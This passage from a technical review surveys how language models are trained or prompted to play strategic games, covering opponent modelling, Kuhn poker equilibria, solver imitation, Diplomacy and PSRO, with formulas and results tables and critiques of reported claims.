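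In the same experiment on Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, training raised the mathematics average much less than switching that reasoning on did. With reasoning off, the average rose from 48.3 to 51.4 with expert search and to 51.0 with the bot. With it on, the untrained model averaged 74.9, and training on expert search added 0.1.

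## Training a model to reason about what the other players will do

SPIRAL and MARSHAL reward a model for the results of its moves, regardless of the reasoning behind them. A model can therefore improve by making fewer illegal moves or calculating odds better, without considering what its opponent believes or plans. Several groups have tried to make models take the other players into account directly. Some prompt a model to form and test theories about its opponent. Others reward it for predicting the opponent correctly, or train it to reproduce the internal states of a partner's network. *ToMPO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls its training method Theory of Mind Policy Optimization, but the reward depends on how closely the model's choices match those of a stronger model.

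### Testing hypotheses about an opponent

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built a game-playing agent around OpenAI's GPT-4 without training any weights. One of their test games is Running With Scissors, in which two players walk around a map, collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors, and then duel. Neither player can see what the other has collected, but each can remember how earlier duels went.

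The record of earlier duels is the input to the procedure. GPT-4 reads it and writes a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, up to five of them, so that it can revise them. GPT-4 then predicts the opponent's next choice under each hypothesis separately. After the duel, the program gives each hypothesis a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct prediction or −1 for a wrong one, and updates its value $V$:

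$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

The agent accepts a hypothesis when its value reaches 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. The agent then plans around that hypothesis and stops writing new ones. A single wrong prediction undoes the acceptance, because it lowers even the maximum value of 1 to 0.4. While no hypothesis is above the threshold, the agent uses its newest one.

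Against an opponent that always played rock, the agent earned an average of 50.5 per episode. Reflexion, a language-model agent that writes itself lessons from its mistakes, earned 17.9. Against a harder opponent, which always played whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice, the agent earned 23.2 and an agent that planned ahead without forming hypotheses earned 21.1. With only five episodes each, that difference is within the margin of error. Cross and colleagues also removed parts of their own agent, and it did worse when it couldn't score and revise its hypotheses. This is better evidence that testing hypotheses helps than the comparisons with other agents, which differ in several ways.

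In a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a similar map, good hypotheses mattered less. The agent had the highest score of the language-model agents against five of ten kinds of opponent. But OPRE, an older reinforcement-learning method, scored higher than the agent against eight of the ten and averaged 48.8 to the agent's 40.8. Cross and colleagues point out that a fixed rule such as always defecting can score well in this game without any inference about the opponent. They also found that their agent wasted time walking to distant resources. The agent did better than OPRE against tit-for-tat, at 52.5 to 37.4, because it cooperated consistently and forgave occasional defections.

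Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, found nearly the opposite when they ran the same procedure with GPT-4o on the prisoner's dilemma without a map. Mutual cooperation gives each player 6 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player nothing. Against tit-for-tat, the agent defected for the immediate 10, tit-for-tat defected in return, and the two stayed in mutual defection. Over ten rounds, constant defection earns the agent 28, compared with 60 for constant cooperation. The agent could predict its opponent's next move correctly and still do worse, because it didn't consider how its own move would change the opponent's move after that.

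Their remedy, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, keeps the hypotheses and adds a review after each round. The review calculates regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best available action against the opponent's actual move. The agent then scores each candidate strategy by its expected payoff against the predicted opponent, minus a penalty for regret. It keeps a strategy that is working and otherwise switches to another or asks GPT-4o for a new one.

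The new agent restored cooperation with tit-for-tat, but the regret formula can't be the reason. The formula holds the opponent's move fixed, and defecting gives a higher payoff against any fixed move. Defecting therefore never produces regret, while cooperating with a cooperator produces a regret of 4. The agent more likely escaped mutual defection because the review prompted GPT-4o to reason about the history of play. That would also fit the result for plain GPT-4o, which had no hypotheses or reviews but scored best against three of the six opponents in this game. The full agent scored best against the other three.

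The additions helped more elsewhere. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the new agent had the highest average reward, but an agent using only hypotheses did about as well against opponents that always made the same choice. The new agent also led in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among battlefields, and its lead grew with the number of possible divisions. The results average five runs per opponent, and most of the opponents follow simple scripts. Liu, Zhang and Wen also offer a proof that the procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium, but it assumes that the opponent's strategy never changes and that the correct hypothesis is among the candidates. Under those assumptions, the agent learns a best response to one opponent, which doesn't necessarily produce an equilibrium.

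Both projects deal with the gap between predicting other players and adapting to them, which Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) measured in some older models in *Position*. The paper calls the first ability "literal" theory of mind and the second "functional" theory of mind. In its simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same choice every time. Llama-2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have fallen short of perfect play by about 0.05 points a round, but it fell short by 0.97, almost the same as choosing at random.

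### Rewarding correct predictions

Training can also reward the prediction itself. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trains a model on the probabilities of its opponents' actions. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) gives separate rewards for reading other players and for changing what they believe or decide. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) rewards written reasoning that matches what the opponent was thinking.

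They train two copies of Qwen3-4B, one for each seat, that play against each other and learn separately. On each turn, the model reads the position, reasons freely and then fills in four fields:

- what the opponent intended by its last move
- what the opponent expects the model to do now
- what the model itself intends
- what the model expects the opponent to do next

Because the opponent fills in the same fields on its own turns, the training program can check the answers. It compares the first field with the intention the opponent wrote down on its previous turn, the second with the prediction it wrote down then, and the fourth with the opponent's next move. An untrained Qwen3-4B rates how well each pair matches from 0 to 1, and the average of the three ratings is the reasoning score.

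The program samples two responses per turn and standardises their scores. It then adds the result, with a weight of 0.2, to the usual advantage from the game's rewards:

$$A_t = \big(R_t - \text{mean}(R)\big) + 0.2\,\frac{S_t - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}$$

Here $R_t$ is the total reward from turn $t$ onward, with a separate average for each role as in MARSHAL, and $S_t$ is the reasoning score. With only two samples, the standardised score is always 1 for the better response and −1 for the worse. Scores of 0.80 and 0.79 therefore have the same effect on training as scores of 0.80 and 0.20.

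The way the program checks predictions about the next move has another weakness. Only one of the two responses continues the game, but the program compares both predictions with the opponent's reply to that response's move. If the other response chose a different move, its prediction may get a low score even if it correctly describes how the opponent would have replied to that move.

The table gives average scores, with a slash between first-mover and second-mover results. The scores use He and colleagues' own scaling, so they aren't comparable with the MARSHAL figures that Yuan and colleagues report. For the last three games, each Strat-Reasoner result comes from a model trained on the simpler game of the same kind.

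| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Mini Hanabi | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.8 / 69.0 | 70.7 / 70.2 | 58.5 | 62.8 / 58.4 | 61.4 / 56.2 | 55.5 |
| SPIRAL | 74.2 / 67.8 | 58.0 / 69.4 | 62.7 | 68.7 / 59.2 | 56.2 / 55.9 | 55.6 |
| MARSHAL | 76.1 / 81.2 | 75.1 / 73.9 | 77.1 | 70.7 / 67.0 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 65.7 |
| Strat-Reasoner | 77.6 / 73.1 | 94.0 / 90.5 | 80.2 | 75.9 / 69.3 | 70.1 / 66.6 | 68.6 |

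Strat-Reasoner beats the untrained model in every column and MARSHAL in most. Its largest lead over MARSHAL, 17 to 19 points, is in Kuhn poker, where the test opponent plays an exact Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, no strategy can earn more against an equilibrium player than equilibrium play does, so the model gains nothing by predicting that opponent's moves. A higher score means that it made fewer mistakes. Some of the lead may also come from specialisation, since Strat-Reasoner trains a separate set of added weights for each seat, whereas MARSHAL uses the same weights for both.

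The clearest evidence for the reasoning score comes from Mini Hanabi. When He and colleagues kept the four fields in the prompt but removed the score from training, the model didn't improve beyond the baseline, so filling in fields about the other player was not enough. Giving the score too much weight hurt performance. With a weight of 0.2, the model finished training with an average return of 2.37 out of a possible 4. With a weight of 0.3, its average return peaked at 2.32 and fell to 1.81 by the end of training, as it learned to match its partner's immediate thinking rather than play the game well.

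The score also depends on what the opponent model writes about its intention and expectation, which may not be what determined its move. In matching these, the model learns to predict how the opponent describes itself. The match on the next action doesn't have this problem.

### Learning a partner's reasoning as vectors

In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B to produce ten vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent a partner's likely reasoning, instead of describing that reasoning in its answer. They argue that a sentence about a partner tends to commit the model to one guess when several may still be plausible.

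The targets come from a second copy of the model, which plays the partner. The partner reasons in text about its own situation, and as it does so its network computes a vector for each token. The training program divides the reasoning into eight stretches and takes the vector at the middle of each, then adds those from the very start and end. The model being trained sees only its own side of the game. It generates ten vectors, feeding each one back into the network as the next input, and training pushes each towards the corresponding target by reducing this loss:

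$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)$$

Here $\hat z_k$ is the model's vector and $z_k$ is the partner's. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model gets no reward for winning or cooperating. In a real game, where the model has no access to the partner's reasoning, it first generates its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

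Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the model in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and in negotiations among six parties. They also tested it in Hanabi and in Decrypto, a word game in which one player decodes a teammate's clues while an interceptor tries to decode them too. They prompted one comparison model to think about its partner. They trained another on the same kind of data, but taught it to describe the partner's reasoning in words.

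| Model | Overcooked score | Negotiations ending in a deal | Decrypto wins as decoder | Decrypto wins as interceptor | Hanabi score (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 62% | 10.4% | 87.4% | 8.9 |
| Prompted to consider partner | 96.4 | 68% | 12.8% | 88.2% | 9.6 |
| Trained to describe partner's reasoning | 97.6 | 64% | 13.6% | 93.0% | 10.6 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 71% | 14.8% | 93.5% | 11.3 |

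In Overcooked, an agent that was told its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the gain that perfect information would give. ToM2Vec also raised the score by an average of 17.3 points when the partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was not used in training. Testing with a different partner matters because the training partner is a copy of the model, and a model could predict a copy simply by working out what it would think in the copy's position.

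The advantage of vectors over words is statistically reliable only in Overcooked. In Decrypto and Hanabi, ToM2Vec's lead over the model trained to use words is small enough to be due to chance. In the negotiations, none of its leads in the share of deals is statistically significant, not even its lead over the untrained model.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked the models directly about their partners in 300 Overcooked situations, with six possible answers to each question. In 52.3% of cases, ToM2Vec identified what the partner believed the model was trying to do, up from 41.7% without training. Its accuracy on the partner's current aim rose from 53.0% to 62.3%, and on the partner's next action from 55.3% to 64.0%. In a version of the test with the boy and the chocolate, one player stores ingredients in cupboards and leaves, and a second player moves them. The trained model correctly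 predicted where the first player would look 88% of the time, compared with 74% before training. It was no better than before at saying where the ingredients were, so the gain was specific to the false belief. But the untrained model also reached 88% when it answered several times and took the majority answer.

### ToMPO: choosing partners, then effort

Zhang and colleagues study games with at least three players. In each round, every player lists the others it wants to link with, and a link forms only if two players list each other. Everyone then sees the resulting network and decides how much effort to invest.

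In the first game, called BCZ after the economists Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, player $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = \alpha_i x_i + \delta\,x_i E_i - \frac{x_i^2}{2} - c\,n_i$$

where $x_i$ is the player's effort, $n_i$ is its number of links and $E_i$ is the total effort of the players it has links with. The first term is the return on the player's own effort, and the second rewards linked players for working hard together. The third is the rising cost of effort, and the last charges $c$ for each link. A player's best effort is $\alpha_i$ plus $\delta$ times the total effort of its partners, so each player has reason to work harder when its partners do.

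Adding links can lower players' payoffs. One of the test settings has eight identical players, with $\alpha = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 0.2$. Without any links, each player's best effort is 1, which gives it a payoff of 0.5. If everyone links to everyone, the best effort rises to about 1.54, but each player's seven links subtract 1.4 from its payoff, leaving it with about $-0.22$.

The second game is a public goods game. Players who have all chosen each other form a group, and each contributes an effort between 0 and 1:

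$$\pi_i = \frac{r\sum_{j \in \text{group}} x_j}{\text{group size}} - x_i$$

With $r = 1.5$, if four players each contribute 1, each earns 0.5. But a player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.375 of it, so each would earn more by contributing nothing. This is a social dilemma, whereas in BCZ a self-interested player would still make some effort.

#### The imitation stage

Zhang and colleagues first tested nine models in these games and chose OpenAI's o3 as the expert. They ran 126 simulations of BCZ, each with four to eight players and ten rounds, and used o3 for every player. The prompt gave o3 steps to follow in its reasoning, which included reviewing the payoffs, weighing costs and benefits, and analysing the other agents when deciding on links.

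Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with seven billion weights, then learned to imitate o3's decisions about effort through supervised fine-tuning. This stage taught it to give valid answers as well as choose sensible efforts. Before it, the model often broke the rules, such as by listing five choices in a six-player game.

#### The rewards for choosing links

Reinforcement learning then trains the choice of links. Qwen2.5-7B always plays as player 0. It reads the history of a game that o3 played and samples several lists of links for the next round. For each list, the program takes the network that o3 chose in that round and replaces player 0's choices with the model's, so the other players don't respond to the new links.

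An invalid list gets a penalty and no further reward. A valid one gets a small reward for following the rules and two rewards for resembling o3's network. The sample-level reward is

$$R_{\text{sample}} = 5\,(0.7\,F_1 + 0.3\,\text{accuracy})$$

Accuracy is the share of choices that agree with o3's. $F_1$ combines the share of the model's links that o3 also chose with the share of o3's links that the model found. The graph-level reward is the share of entries in the whole network that agree with o3's, over all $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different players:

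$$R_{\text{graph}} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of entries that differ}}{N(N-1)}$$

The program standardises the sample-level reward within the group of rollouts, as GRPO does, to get the advantage $A^S$. The graph-level advantage compares a rollout with the best graph-level reward in its group and with the best so far under the same game settings. The two are then combined:

$$A^G = 0.8\,(R_{\text{graph}} - R_{\text{best in group}}) + 0.2\,(R_{\text{graph}} - R_{\text{best so far}})$$

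$$A = 0.8\,A^S + 0.2\,A^G$$

Suppose that in a four-player game, o3, as player 0, chose to link to players 1 and 2 but not to player 3. The model samples four lists. In this example, the sample-level reward compares player 0's three choices with o3's three, while the graph-level reward compares all 12 entries. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the sample-level reward compares whole networks, but they describe it as emphasising the model's own list.

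The rollout that links only to player 1 has one correct link but includes only half of o3's links, so $F_1$ is 0.67. Two of its three choices match o3's, so accuracy is also 0.67, and the sample-level reward is 3.33. The group's average is 3.03, which gives an $A^S$ of 0.16. One of the 12 entries in the network differs, so the graph-level reward is 0.92. The best in the group is 1, the highest possible, so $A^G$ is −0.08. The combined advantage is $0.8 \times 0.16 - 0.2 \times 0.08 = 0.11$.

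| Player 0 links to | Sample-level reward | Graph-level reward | $A^S$ | $A^G$ | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (same as o3) | 5.00 | 1.00 | +1.06 | 0 | +0.85 |
| 1 only | 3.33 | 0.92 | +0.16 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.80 | 0.92 | +0.41 | −0.08 | +0.31 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0.75 | −1.64 | −0.25 | −1.36 |

Nine of the 12 entries are o3's own choices for the other three players, so they match regardless of what the model does. Only mistakes in player 0's list can lower the graph-level reward, and the sample-level reward already counts those. The graph-level reward adds no information about the other players, and in this example it changes the combined advantage by at most 0.05.

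Zhang and colleagues' GRPO model also learns to copy o3's links, because it starts from the same imitation stage and uses the same sample-level reward as ToMPO. ToMPO adds only the graph-level term to the advantage.

### ToMPO's results

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models in four settings, running three 20-round simulations in each. They report that o3 played the other players in the training data, but don't say what played them in the tests. In two of the BCZ settings, each round has an extra step, with players either choosing their effort twice or proposing provisional links before final ones.

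Zhang and colleagues measure compliance with the rules, closeness to the individually best effort, and total welfare divided by the number of rounds. The first two have a maximum of 1. For compliance, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.65 and 0.95, and every other model scored at least 0.99. The table gives closeness to the best effort before the slash and welfare after it.

| Model | BCZ | BCZ, two effort steps | BCZ, two link steps | Public goods |
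|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0 / 0.09 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.01 | 0.07 / −0.11 | 0 / 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.39 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.03 | 0.24 / −0.11 | 0 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.05 / −0.20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.24 | 1 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.38 / 0.08 | 0 / 0.53 | 0 / −0.02 | 0 / 0.10 |
| After imitation | 0 / −0.09 | 0 / 0.17 | 0 / −0.02 | 0 / 0.10 |
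| Imitation plus GRPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.99 | 0.12 / −0.03 | 0 / 0.11 |
| Imitation plus ToMPO | 0 / 0.03 | 0 / 1.34 | 0.16 / −0.02 | 0 / 0.25 |

The headline claim is that ToMPO beats GRPO by 35% "in terms of model output compliance and cooperative outcomes". The figure matches one result, welfare in BCZ with two effort steps, where GRPO scores 0.99 and ToMPO scores 1.34. Compliance can't have contributed, because it was already perfect under GRPO in every setting, and even after imitation alone. A second claim is an 18% improvement over models 100 times larger. This may come from the public goods game, where ToMPO's welfare is 0.25 and DeepSeek-V3's is 0.07, but that is a difference of 0.18 points, not 18%.

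ToMPO's welfare is higher than GRPO's in all four settings, which is some evidence of a real effect. But two of the differences are only 0.03 and 0.01, and the results table doesn't show how much scores varied between the three simulations. It is also hard to see from the worked example how the graph-level term could cause a large improvement. Variation between training runs could account for much of the difference, and Zhang and colleagues report only one trained model for each method.

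In the plain BCZ game, training made the model worse on two of the three measures. Welfare fell from 0.08 in the untrained model to 0.03 after ToMPO, and closeness to the best effort fell from 0.38 to 0. The imitation stage caused the damage. It reduced welfare to −0.09, and ToMPO only partly reversed that drop.

After training with ToMPO, closeness to the individually best effort is zero in three of the four settings. The measure is one minus the ratio of the distance between actual and best efforts to the size of the best efforts, with a floor at zero. A group therefore scores zero if it makes no effort or overshoots by 100% or more. A low score is not a concern in the public goods game, because when $r = 1.5$ the selfish optimum in any group of two or more is to contribute nothing. Qwen3-235B scored 1 in that game and created no welfare.

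The zero in BCZ with two effort steps is harder to dismiss, but the payoff rules are uncertain. One of the published prompts for BCZ describes a different formula, under which a player's payoff rises with their partners' efforts and falls with their own. A selfish player should then make no effort. If the players saw that prompt during the tests, the individual-optimum score measured them against the solution to a different game.

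### Whether ToMPO trains theory of mind

Under ToMPO, the model earns the full reward by listing the links that o3 listed. It never has to predict what another player believes or will do, and the reward doesn't check for such a prediction. If o3 tended to link to everyone when links were cheap, a model that learned this rule would score well without considering any other player. By contrast, Strat-Reasoner and ToM2Vec both compare the model's output with something another player thought or did.

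A model can also match o3's network without building a good one. In the first round of tests, o3 reached 88% of the best possible welfare in the public goods game, more than any other model. But in a BCZ game with different kinds of players and a limit on effort, it reached less than 1%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached about five times as much.

The strongest argument for the name rests on what Riemer and colleagues call functional theory of mind. They argue that an agent should be judged on how well it adapts to the others, which it can do without an explicit model of their minds. By that standard, a reward doesn't have to involve beliefs. The model reads a full record of every player's links, efforts and payoffs, and o3 was prompted to analyse the other agents before choosing. If o3's links reflect that analysis, a model that learns to reproduce them from the same record may also learn which signs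 of cooperation or free-riding to respond to.

Riemer and colleagues measure this kind of adaptation by comparing a model's total payoff with what the best possible policy would have earned against the same partners. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their closest measure is how far a model's effort is from the individually best level, which covers the choice of effort but not the choice of links that ToMPO trains. A direct test would keep the payoffs the same, replace some hard-working partners with free riders, and check whether the model stops linking to them.

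## Equilibrium and exploitability as training targets

A model that has learned to predict particular players may do badly against someone who behaves differently. In two-player zero-sum games, training it towards equilibrium instead sacrifices some winnings against weak opponents to protect it against any opponent. Kuhn poker, which SPIRAL and MARSHAL both used for training, is small enough to calculate this trade-off exactly.

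### What a bluff is worth in Kuhn poker

The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check (bet nothing) or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can check or bet one chip. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

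Suppose the first player checks with a queen and the second player bets. A second player with the king should always bet here, because the queen might call. But if the second player bets only kings, the first player can fold every queen and lose just the one chip already in the pot. Betting some jacks as a bluff makes folding riskier. If the second player bets a jack with probability $b$, a first player who calls with the queen wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of

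$$\frac{2b - 2}{1 + b}$$

This equals −1, the result of folding, when $b = 1/3$. In equilibrium, the second player therefore bluffs with one jack in three. They also call a bet with one queen in three, and win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

A second player who never bluffs but otherwise plays this way still wins 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent. An opponent who notices will fold every queen to a bet and bet every king, and will win 1/18 per hand instead of losing it. Never bluffing therefore costs the second player 1/9 of a chip per hand.

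Exploiting this weakness makes the first player exploitable too. If the first player bets only kings and always folds queens, a second player who notices can bluff with every jack after a check and fold to every bet. The first player then loses 1/3 of a chip per hand, six times the equilibrium loss.

### Imitating a solver

Poker solvers, which compute equilibrium strategies, commonly use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The solver plays both sides many times. In each situation, it keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than its current mix of actions. This total is the action's regret, and the solver plays actions with high regret more often. For example, if the first player folds too many queens, bluffing with a jack builds up regret and the solver starts to bluff more. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies it has used approaches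 an equilibrium.

The most direct way to teach a language model this skill is supervised fine-tuning on the solver's moves. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta et al., 2025) trained Llama-3-8B on 110,000 decisions from no-limit Texas hold'em. In the test situations, the trained model chose the solver's action 80.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4. But when the two models played each other, GPT-4 won 22 times the minimum bet per 100 hands.

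GPT-4 and the trained model played only 1,000 hands, too few to establish which is the better player, but the records show a gap in the training. GPT-4 sometimes opened the betting against a player who had raised in the previous round, a move that solvers rarely make. It did this 15 times and won every time. The trained model had seen few examples of the move because its data came from games in which both sides played like a solver.

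The labels may also have taught the model to play too passively. Zhuang and colleagues selected situations in which the solver takes one action more than half the time, and labeled that action correct. Under the same rule in Kuhn poker, the second player would check every jack and fold every queen to a bet, because the equilibrium bluffs with only a third of jacks and calls with only a third of queens. A model that learned those labels perfectly would lose 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response instead of winning 1/18. The trained Llama model did fold too often and bet too little after the first round, although nobody tested whether the labels were the cause. *SpinGPT* (2025) follows imitation with reinforcement learning on solver-generated hands.

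Diplomacy has too many moves for a model to imitate whole turns easily. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player may have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, have a language model choose one unit's order at a time, with the orders already chosen included in its prompt. To create training data, an older program called DipNet plays games, and a search procedure estimates the value of the possible moves. The target policy is

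$$\pi^*(a) \propto \tau(a)^{\beta}\, e^{Q(a)}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that DipNet, which learned from human games, would choose move $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the move's estimated value. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the policy stays to human play. Fine-tuning gives more weight to orders with higher estimated values.

In a version of Diplomacy without messages, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another. DipLLM won 22.3% of its games against a mix of opponents and Cicero won 20.5%, while a player no better than its opponents would win 14.3%. DipLLM's success depended on choosing orders one at a time. A model fine-tuned to write all its orders at once won no games against six DipNets, while DipLLM won 25.2%. DipLLM used an estimated 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but that data came from existing Diplomacy programs, so the figure doesn't show how much data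 an agent would need to learn the game from scratch.

### Rewarding closeness to equilibrium

Training a model to imitate a solver requires the solver's answer to every training problem, while training it with a reward only requires a way to measure how far its answer is from equilibrium. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on zero-sum games defined by a payoff table.

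The model, Qwen3.5-9B, sees a table $A$ showing what the row player wins from the column player for each pair of actions. It then writes the probabilities with which each player should choose its actions, $p$ for the row player and $q$ for the column player. The equilibrium residual is

$$E(A, p, q) = \max_i\,(Aq)_i - \min_j\,(p^{\top}A)_j$$

The first term is the most the row player could earn against $q$. The second is what the row player would earn by playing $p$ against the column player's best response. The two are equal only at equilibrium. To get a reward between 0 and 1, Nie and colleagues divide the residual by twice the range of payoffs in the table and subtract the result from 1.

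In matching pennies, if Even plays heads 70% of the time and Odd plays heads and tails equally, the residual is $0 - (-0.4) = 0.4$. The payoffs range from −1 to 1, so the reward is $1 - 0.4/4 = 0.9$. An answer counts as a success only if its reward is above 0.9, so this one narrowly fails.

One set of models learned to imitate a solver's answers, while another trained with GRPO on the residual reward without being given any solutions. Both sets trained only on games with two or three actions per player. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts succeeded. It also includes a baseline in which each player always takes the action with the best worst-case payoff.

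| Actions per player | Untrained model | Simple rule | Trained on solver's answers | Trained on residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 72% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 18% | 74% | 97% | 66% |
| 5 | 2% | 28% | 61% | 37% |
| 7 | 0% | 10% | 32% | 18% |

Imitation did better than the residual reward at every size. The residual reward didn't match the simple rule on games with three actions, and its results varied widely. Three training runs scored 58%, 40% and 14% on games with five actions.

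In theory, the residual is a more stable target than a solver's answer, which a tiny change in payoffs can completely change. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is 50-50 however small the stakes, but if they fall to zero, every strategy is an equilibrium and a solver may return "always heads". The residual of any fixed answer changes by at most twice the largest change in a payoff. The residual also gives the maximum reward to every equilibrium, whereas imitating a solver's label rewards only one. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with any share of jacks from zero to a third, provided it adjusts its other choices to match. But when Nie and colleagues tested the models on payoffs drawn from a different distribution, the residual's advantage didn't appear reliably. With eight actions per player, imitation averaged 49% and varied little between runs, while the residual reward averaged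 36% and varied by about 29 points.

Nie and colleagues divide the models' behaviour into three regimes. In "semantic lookup", the untrained model gives perfect answers for famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma but fails on unnamed tables of numbers. Showing it solved examples reduced its success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%. In "learned approximate computation", the trained models solve new games and give nearly equivalent answers when the rows or columns change order, as they would if they were really calculating.

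The third regime, "output-interface failure", begins at about 12 actions per player, where success falls to nearly zero. Prompt length can't explain the drop, because models trained on a solver's answers still solved 95% of three-action games after Nie and colleagues added nine actions per player that no sensible player would choose. The regime's name is misleading, since the larger obstacle seems to be the calculation itself. On full 12-action games, the same models gave validly formatted answers 99% of the time but solved only about 1%. Models trained to write out their working first gave valid answers 93% of the time and solved only 4%.

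*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases rewards on regret in poker. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate about 5,000 of a solver's moves, each with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each action according to how far its regret was above or below the average for the available actions. Dai and colleagues also trained a version that started with the same imitation but was rewarded only for the outcomes of self-play. The table gives average chips won per 100 games against a mixture of older programs and language models.

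| Training | Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| None | −28.8 | −47.9 |
| Imitation, then reward for outcomes | +10.7 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then reward based on regret | +17.1 | −9.8 |

Judging every move helped most in Leduc, the larger game, where the final result is weak evidence of which moves were good. But the best model still lost 34 chips per 100 games to a CFR solver. Dai and colleagues therefore trained another version, ToolPoker, to consult a solver during play, which reduced the loss to 3 chips per 100 games. Most of that skill comes from the solver, since the model mainly has to call it and follow its output.

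*PokerSkill* (2026) uses neither training nor solver calls. A program analyses each situation and gives the language model only the relevant rules from a library that human experts wrote. The combination competes with systems that took millions of processor-hours to build, although neither the rules nor the model plays well alone. Solvers may still have contributed indirectly, because poker experts learn from them.

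### Growing a population of strategies

CFR has to cover every situation in a game. Policy space response oracles (PSRO) work with a small set of complete strategies instead, and repeat four steps:

1. Play every strategy in the set against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. Find the equilibrium of the resulting table, which says how often to use each strategy.
3. Find a best response to that mixture.
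4. Add the best response to the set.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the set of strategies contains only "always rock", the best response is "always paper". With both in the set, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next addition is "always scissors". With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat that.

The third step usually requires training a neural network through millions of games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the best response as a short program. The prompt contains the rules and either the code of the strategies to beat or a description of them. In one version, Gemini revises a losing program up to ten times. Another version uses AlphaEvolve, which generates many variants of a program and keeps the best.

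The results were tested in 1,000-throw rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs from old competitions. Random play averages zero against every opponent, so a player can average more than zero only by finding patterns in an opponent's choices.

| Method | Average winnings | Largest loss to any one program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's code, improved by AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Gemini's code, revised when losing | 159.8 | 37.7 |
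| Gemma 3 predicting the next throw, no PSRO | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Among the three methods that used language models, those with higher winnings also had larger worst losses. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak strategies gradually drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so each new program trains mainly against strong ones and gains little from learning to beat weak ones. The worst loss was measured against only these 43 opponents, and an opponent built to exploit a particular program might win much more.

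Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (*Game of Thoughts*, 2025) apply similar ideas to single moves, without training any weights. They repeatedly ask Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, for a move and treat the frequencies of its answers as a level-0 strategy. They then tell it that its opponent will probably make a particular move, taken from the previous level, and ask for a response. In two of their three methods, a simulation plays these responses against further moves from earlier levels, and the responses that win most often form the next level.

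The three methods differ in which earlier strategies the model responds to. It can respond to the last level only, to an equal mixture of all earlier levels, or to the equilibrium of the moves found so far, as in PSRO. The table gives the exploitability of the final strategies, where lower is better. In Tennis Coach, each of two coaches decides the order in which their four players compete. In the auction, all bidders pay their bids, but only the highest bidder gets the prize.

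| Game | Last level | All earlier levels | Equilibrium (PSRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis Coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

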